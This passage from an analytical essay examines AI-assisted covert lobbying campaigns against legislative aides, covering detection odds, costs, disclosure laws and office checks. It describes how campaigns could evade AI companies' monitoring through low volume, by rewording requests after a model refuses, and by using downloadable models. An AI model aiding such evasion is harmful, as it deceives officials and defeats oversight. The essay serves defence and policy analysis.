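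The 0.15 figure is the expected number of decisions of any kind, but the crane manufacturer wants one particular decision, and the chair listens to perhaps ten people. At the invented rates, approaching those ten has about a 0.3 per cent chance of success. To get an even chance, the sponsor would have to make each approach more than 200 times as likely to succeed. AI could help with that through whatever it can do for a single relationship, but not through its ability to write to thousands of people.

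### The chance that somebody reports it

Anyone approached may also report it. If each of *n* contacts independently has a probability *p* of reporting, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Contacts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

If each contact has a 1 per cent chance of producing a report, a campaign against 500 people is almost certain to produce at least one, while a campaign against 50 will more likely than not produce none. If a sponsor could identify 50 influential people, targeting them instead of 500 random ones would therefore cut the risk of a report by more than half without weakening the results.

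A report ends the campaign only if somebody takes it seriously and connects it to the other letters, which existing reporting systems may or may not do. If the first report does end it, and the sponsor approaches people one at a time, the campaign will reach about 100 people on average before it stops, and the expected result falls from 0.15 decisions to 0.03. An AI could avoid this problem by approaching all 500 on the same morning, if a single message is enough. That doesn't help much if persuading people takes three months of letters, because a report in the second week would interrupt nearly every exchange.

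The assumption of independence fails once targets talk to each other. Two aides who discuss the same helpful engineer over lunch may find that he told one he works in the north and the other that he has retired. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of targets. Ten people form 45 pairs, 50 form 1,225, and 500 form nearly 125,000. If each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of comparing notes and noticing something wrong, a campaign against 50 people has a 71 per cent chance of being discovered in this way alone.

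The people around one committee chair compare notes all the time, unlike strangers scattered across a country, who rarely do. If each pair among her ten advisers has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the manipulation, the chance that some pair will is about 90 per cent. So the small, concentrated campaign that looks safest in the table is the one most likely to be discovered through conversation. It is also the one that can supply the repeated confirmations a doubtful claim needs, but only if the advisers talk to each other.

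Whether their conversations reinforce the claim or prompt someone to question it depends on how they repeat it. "I hear the exemption is perfectly safe" reinforces the claim, but adding that the assurance came from "an engineer called Martin" invites someone to ask who Martin is. People often drop the source when they repeat a fact, particularly once they think of it as their own opinion. In Zelizer's experiment, the officemates followed several weeks after the briefing, and he could not tell whether they had discussed the research at length or only noticed a colleague's position. If people often follow a colleague's position without discussing it, influence can spread without anyone hearing anything they could check.

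Warnings can also spread by word of mouth. If one aide discovers that an engineer is fake, the acquaintances who would have repeated the claim can warn others about him instead. Because the warning is news, they need to hear it only once.

### What it would cost

A campaign against 500 people would be large compared with the circles it targeted. Washington had roughly 13,000 registered lobbyists in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying disclosures. Federal law allows each House member 18 permanent staff, or about 7,800 for the 435 voting members, and many of these staff handle schedules and constituents' problems. The ten states in Grose and colleagues' survey had more than 6,000 registered lobbyists. An AI could write to all of these people, but only a few dozen would be relevant to a campaign on port cranes.

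Spending on lawful lobbying gives an idea of what human effort costs. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 figure of more than $3 billion a year for lobbying Congress, and OpenSecrets put federal lobbying at about $4.4 billion in 2024. The 2024 total comes to about $340,000 per registered lobbyist. That is a fair guide to what a client spends on a year of a lobbyist's work, including offices, support staff and profit as well as the lobbyist's pay.

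In late 2025, Anthropic charged $5 for every million tokens Claude Opus 4.5 read and $25 for every million it wrote. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. If an agent read two million tokens about each target over a year, including the target's replies, and wrote 100,000, about the length of a short novel, it would cost $12.50 per target, or $6,250 for all 500. If one human could manage 50 targets a year, the same campaign would need ten people and cost about $3.4 million. Prices vary between models and change often, but the AI would still be far cheaper at ten times this cost.

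The value of the decision complicates the apparent conclusion that labour was the obstacle. At the invented rates, each approach has a 0.03 per cent chance of changing a decision. A human approach costs about $6,800, so it would pay for itself only if the decision were worth more than about $22 million. An AI approach would pay for itself if the decision were worth more than about $42,000.

The crane exemption, valued at $200 million in an earlier example, was therefore worth pursuing with human letter-writers, as were many clauses in tax and spending bills over the past fifty years. If sponsors mostly didn't try, or tried and failed, the cost of labour can't have been the main reason. Either they feared exposure, which this calculation leaves out, they had nobody credible to send, or they did it and nobody found out.

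### Credible identity as the limit

Credibility is probably the harder limit for decisions of that size. Legislators responded to research from a caucus staff member but not to the same research from an advocate they knew, though both briefings must have cost about the same to deliver. Writing more often doesn't seem to make up for lower credibility. Camp and colleagues repeated one of their experiments a year later with the same college lobbyist and largely the same legislators. Support was 2.4 per cent among those who received his research in neither year, 3.2 per cent among those who received it once and 1.2 per cent among those who received it twice. These differences amount to only one or two legislators, so they don't show that repetition backfires, but there is no sign that it works. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's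 staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

Credibility is also hard to scale. If one invented engineer wrote to every expert on cranes, some of them would compare notes, and ten new engineers appearing in the same small field within a year would look even stranger. A sponsor who impersonates a real person can draw only on that person's limited circle, and the real person may call one of its members at any time, which could expose the impersonation. The tokens for a year of accurate help cost little, but a sponsor facing a vote in the spring doesn't have a year to build trust.

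Sponsors could not all succeed at once. Camp and colleagues mention what statisticians call the piranha problem. Dozens of things, from party leaders to phone calls, supposedly influence a legislator, but they cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects. If twenty sponsors each ran a campaign targeting the people around the same chair, most would have to fail, whatever success rates the first sponsor had achieved.

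Cost probably did limit manipulation at lower levels of government. Few sponsors would have paid a person to spend weeks courting the clerk who drafts a town's parking contract, or the volunteer who advises a county on where to allow a quarry. Such decisions are often worth more than $42,000 but less than $22 million to somebody. The people who make them have few staff, and a stranger who knows the subject may be the only expert who has ever written to them. They also have less reason than a congressional aide to suspect that the stranger isn't a real person.

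## Whether such a campaign would be noticed and stopped

An aide in a national legislature has more protection against such a campaign than a clerk drafting a town's parking contract, who may have only her own judgement to rely on. Lobbyists have to name their clients, AI companies look for covert campaigns among their users, and security staff warn offices about impostors. But lawmakers and companies designed most of these safeguards to counter paid lobbyists, mass propaganda or theft, so they may not catch a private letter from an engineer who doesn't exist.

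### What disclosure laws require

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists of federal officials to register and report whom they work for. It covers only lobbyists who spend at least a fifth of the time they work for a client on lobbying, and a firm can skip registration for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 covers a wider range of political work, including publicity, for foreign governments, parties and companies. A foreign company's lobbyists can usually register instead under the 1995 act, which requires less detail.

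Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began in July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign state to influence British politics must register the arrangement within 28 days. Stricter rules cover almost any work for states that ministers have singled out, initially Russia and Iran. Organisations must join the EU institutions' joint Transparency Register before they can, for example, meet a European commissioner.

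The EU is also planning a law on lobbying for foreign governments. The European Parliament's *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government* describes the original proposal, from December 2023, under which national registers would publish the country behind the lobbying, its main goals and the yearly sums. The version in the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) counts drafting amendments, writing policy papers and taking part in hearings as lobbying. A think tank that offered the harbour bill's exemption on a foreign government's behalf would therefore have to register first. Nobody has to comply yet. Member states agreed their own position only on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026), and The Brussels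 Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that negotiations with the Parliament come next. It also reports that the country whose officials are being lobbied would enforce the rules.

| Rule | Who has to register | Would it cover a private foreign crane manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbyists above the thresholds | If it hired a lobbyist in Washington |
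| FARA | People doing political work in the US for a foreign government, party or company | Yes, unless its lobbyists registered under the 1995 act |
| British scheme | People whom a foreign state directs to influence politics | Only if a foreign state was behind it |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that want certain kinds of access | Only if it wanted that access |
| Planned EU law | People lobbying for a non-EU government | Only if its actions could be attributed to a government |

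All of these rules depend on someone who knows about the sponsor and is willing to report it, and a deceived intermediary doesn't know. The port operators' lobbyist who passes on a false cost figure already reports his real client. The expert who gets her data from a supposed engineer has no client, and no register covers the chair's friend. If a front organisation hires an honest lobbyist, he will name the front. American law also requires him to name any organisation that gives his client more than $5,000 a quarter for the lobbying and takes an active part in directing it, but he can report only what the front tells him. Only the person running the persona has broken the law, and that person may well live abroad.

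The British scheme goes slightly further than the others, because someone can commit an offence by failing to register an arrangement they "ought reasonably to know" is with a foreign state. That gives a consultant a reason to ask where a generous new client gets its money. The aide has no arrangement with anyone, so the scheme gives them no such reason to ask questions.

The aide also learns little if a correspondent isn't on a register, because almost none of the engineers, academics and voters who write to him honestly are on one either.

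Disclosure rules work better on sponsors who hire people openly. Much of what is known about Israel's payments for websites aimed at chatbots comes from FARA filings. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that a campaign changed anything, because wilfully failing to register under FARA is itself a crime. The risk of prosecution could deter the people a foreign sponsor needs inside the country, such as someone to represent an invented institute at conferences.

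The threat of prosecution weakened in February 2025. Within hours of becoming US attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The law firm King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) points out that espionage takes information out of the United States, so the limit may exclude operations that put information in. A campaign against the aide would put information in. Weeks earlier, the Justice Department had proposed rules to widen FARA's reach, according to Skadden's *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* (2025).

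Bondi's memorandum kept civil enforcement, so the Justice Department could still sue to make someone register. Lawyers have disputed how long the memorandum's limit lasted, and Caplin & Drysdale's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead* argues that a later executive order restarted enforcement. Neither change matters much for a sponsor with no one in the country.

### Rules for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer than any other rule to addressing this problem explicitly. Its clause on harmful manipulation covers high-stakes decision-makers but doesn't mention the people they listen to (full text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that signs the code must write scenarios of how its model could cause such harm, test the model, decide how much risk is acceptable and monitor it after release. The tests should draw out as much of the model's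 capability as a real misuser could.

A developer could do all this without considering committee aides. It might test persuasion on the general public, as nearly all researchers have, and describe a scenario about an election. The code does suggest recording how test conditions differ from real ones, so a careful developer would at least have to admit that nobody had tested the model on advisers.

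The code also sets no specific deadline for reporting manipulation. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The nearest category to manipulation is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which has a 15-day deadline, but a misleading letter about port cranes would not clearly count as one.

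Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released models that anyone can download, are not on the list. They must still obey the underlying AI Act if they offer models in the EU, but they can show compliance in other ways. The Commission could not begin enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret the clause on manipulation.

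Developers have disagreed about whether their safety frameworks should cover manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's framework at the time had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion, although the company's terms of use forbid influence operations.

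None of this would do much to protect the aide. The frameworks are meant to catch models that could cause a catastrophe, and a far less capable model can write a convincing letter about crane software. The companies' terms of use and investigators are more relevant to him.

Other laws concern labelling. EU rules in force since August 2026 require people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) explains that the definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video. The rules might therefore apply to the false engineer's photograph or voice, but not to his letters. California requires some automated accounts to disclose that they are automated, but only if they are used to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, which does not include a committee vote. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified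 Influence Operations* reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. Even where labelling laws apply, someone who is already lying about his identity will not label his letters as AI-written.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies mostly see a campaign while the operator is still preparing it, a stage that no legislature's security office can see. This has allowed Anthropic to stop several operations before they reached an audience.

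Most of the clues that gave away recent operations came from volume and repetition. Anthropic uncovered a network of about 70 false news sites run by a French advertising agency. The sites shared hosting and once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. A man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to run a program that produced false stories in fixed batches. An operation against ten advisers would produce a few letters a week, each different, and much of the work would look like an honest consultant's.

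Suppose 200,000 people use one company's AI in a month to help them write to officials, and 20 of them are running covert campaigns. If an automated check catches 90 per cent of the covert users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 18 covert users and about 2,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags will have done anything wrong. Investigators would have to read a lot of private political correspondence to find the 18, and many honest users would object.

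Outside tips can solve part of this problem. Anthropic began its investigation of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project contacted it. An aide who reported a suspicious letter to an AI company might give its investigators a similar lead, since they could search for the letter's text, but this would work only if the operator had used that company's model.

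A model's refusals help less than they seem to. When Claude refused parts of a Turkish firm's work on elections in Malaysia, the firm reworded its requests and kept building. And a model has no reason to refuse a request to draft a polite letter on crane safety.

The company's investigators usually lose track of text once it leaves the company's system. Anthropic could not establish which customers had paid the French agency. Anthropic shares its findings with other companies, which can then remove accounts. Removing accounts does not retract an email the aide has already read, but someone could still warn him about it.

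Operators who run downloadable models on their own computers avoid the companies' monitoring altogether, as the people targeting Japan's prime minister apparently did. The EU code lists a developer's release strategy and the ease of removing a model's safeguards as sources of risk, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.

### Checks an office can make

Most published advice for people in policy circles deals with impostors. The FBI recommends independently finding a phone number for the supposed sender and calling it, and agreeing on a secret word with relatives. If someone the target knows well writes from a new number or app, the target should confirm the change through a channel the two have used before. The FBI also advises against giving an associate's contact details to anyone known only online. Following that advice would make it harder for an operation to move from one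 adviser to the next.

These checks take a few minutes and work well against impersonation, however good the impostor's AI is. They are much more reliable than looking for flaws in the message, since the FBI warns that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. A video call is also weak proof of identity. In 2024 Senator Ben Cardin spoke to a deepfake of Ukraine's former foreign minister, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025).

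Lobbyists and think tanks have to work out whether a request from a legislature is real. *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair* (Desai, Mariotti and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's advice to its clients after hackers posed as Representative Moolenaar, recommends treating any supposed email from Congress as suspicious unless it comes from a .gov address. It also recommends writing a one-page procedure that lists the phone numbers of committee offices and of staff the client has already verified, and rehearsing for a fake "request from Congress" that arrives at a sensitive moment.

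Calling a known number exposes someone impersonating a real person, but whoever invents an engineer can also supply a phone number and answer it. The aide would have to ring the port where the engineer says he works. If he claims to be retired or self-employed, there may be nobody to ring. A front organisation is harder still to expose, because it may have a real office and honest employees who confirm everything.

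The law-firm advice also makes it harder to share information about suspicious emails. Desai and colleagues tell clients to send these emails to their lawyers first, so that the discussion stays legally privileged. This protects the client, but other organizations, such as think tanks, may never hear about the email. The FBI asks victims to report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which is sensible when someone has asked for money or a password. But a letter that only recommends an exemption for existing cranes doesn't look like a crime, so the aide might reasonably feel silly reporting it.

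A legislature could fill this gap by appointing one person to receive reports of odd approaches from any office. That person would look for the same name, organisation or unusual figure in reports from several offices. Aides would not have to prove anything, and an honest engineer who had written to four committees would not be harmed as long as the reports stayed private. A shared contact would also make targets much more likely to compare their experiences.

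### A free study from a new centre

Suppose the aide receives a study from the Centre for Port Resilience, which he has never heard of. The study puts the cost of replacing a crane's software at $400,000, twice his own estimate, and recommends exempting cranes already in service. It is well written, and he has a draft due on Thursday.

He first looks up the centre in the company register and finds that it is five months old. That proves little, since honest think tanks start out new too. One of its listed authors is a professor, so he gets her number from her university and calls. She says she did write the section on maintenance, for a normal fee, and believes all of it. She doesn't know who funds the centre.

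He then emails the centre to ask who paid for the study and whether the funder saw a draft. The centre replies that its donors prefer to stay anonymous. Next he traces the $400,000 figure. The study cites a trade magazine, a consultant's note and a conference paper, but all three took the number from one survey, which the centre ran itself. Finally, he rings two ports that have already replaced the software and learns that they paid $180,000 and $230,000.

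After most of an afternoon's work, he still doesn't know whether the centre is a front or an honest group that wrote a poor study. Suppose one in ten new centres that send him free work is a front, and that 90 per cent of fronts and 40 per cent of honest new centres refuse to name their donors. This centre's refusal then raises the chance that it is a front from 10 to 20 per cent. Its main figure also relies on a single hidden source. If the same is true of 80 per cent of fronts and 20 per cent of honest centres, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

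But he can deal with the figure without settling that question. He can use the ports' prices, since his two phone calls to ports helped him more than all his research into the centre. He can also tell the chair that the centre's estimate comes from one survey with an undisclosed funder. If she later hears $400,000 from the lobbyist or the expert, she can ask whether they got it from the same source.

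His method would not catch a study that was accurate but selective. If the centre had reported true prices and left out the accidents, the ports would have confirmed its numbers. To notice this, he would need to ask an opponent of the exemption what the study leaves out. An aide with six bills to draft also won't spend an afternoon checking every document, so he should save this method for a figure or sentence about to go into a law.

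### Who else is watching

The US government has cut back several bodies that tracked foreign influence. Bondi's memorandum disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources for more pressing work and "end risks of further weaponization", as quoted on FARA.us, a website about the act. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that moved the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, opened in 2022, to two other bodies. Her office called the centre redundant and said it had infringed Americans' constitutional rights by coordinating with social media companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war*. The office also said the changes had not affected core functions and that the country's ability to counter foreign influence had "never been stronger".

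Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) relays a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. CNN based its report on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. Intelligence officers were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but cuts had made it harder to pass on what they knew. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also found that cooperation with states and companies was weakening.

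The same weakness would matter more for advisers, because voters can hear about a false video from a newspaper, but an aide can learn that a think tank is a front only if somebody tells his office. An intelligence agency might know who pays for the Centre for Port Resilience, perhaps from intercepted messages, even though the aide could not find out by phoning around.

The free-speech objection has some force where officials pressed companies to remove Americans' posts. It has much less where an agency tells a committee who wrote to it, because nobody loses the ability to speak. But a government could also use such private warnings to discredit critics by calling them foreign fronts, and the committee may be unable to check the claim. Warnings would be safer if they stated the evidence as far as secrecy allowed and gave the accused organisation a chance to answer.

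Private firms have taken over some of the work of detecting influence campaigns. They mostly search public material on behalf of paying customers, so a poorly funded county planning office is unlikely to benefit, although it may need help more than Congress does.

### What the safeguards cost

Registering takes a small charity nearly as much effort as it takes a large company, which already employs lawyers. The European Parliament notes that the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, complained that the planned law's definition of lobbying was too complex for individuals and small businesses. Civil Society Europe fears that governments could use the law to attack charities, and expects it to be ineffective against foreign interference. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* says that officials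 in the Western Balkans and Turkey, where authorities have already used transparency rules to stigmatise charities, could cite the law to support "foreign agent" laws.

The European Parliament tried to address these worries. The Brussels Times reported that its version exempts media services, legal advice, academic research and foreign grants unrelated to lobbying. The text also states that registration alone should not create distrust. But an invented institute would describe its work as research. Narrower exemptions would burden many honest scholars, and a dishonest sponsor could still lie about something else.

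If the EU must have a lobbying law, Civil Society Europe would prefer one that covers all paid lobbying, whoever funds it. That seems the better design for the harbour case, because it would cover a private manufacturer as well as a government and would not single out foreigners. However, the deceived aide would still have nothing to disclose.

Caution inside offices can also do harm. Suppose 100 strangers write to the committee about cranes in a year and five of them are personas. If the aide stops reading letters from strangers, he avoids the five fake letters but also misses 95 honest ones, some from people who know more about cranes than anyone in the capital. Foreign engineers and recent immigrants would probably suffer most, because their employers are harder to ring and their names might arouse suspicion for no good reason.

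Americans also have a constitutional right to petition the government, and US courts broadly protect anonymous political speech. A law requiring all correspondents to prove their identity would therefore face serious legal difficulties. It would also silence some of the people an aide most needs to hear from. If an employee of the crane manufacturer wanted to warn him that the remote-access function was unsafe, she might have to write under a false name to keep her job, and she would then fail any identity check. The aide could still ask a government engineer to test her claim on a crane.
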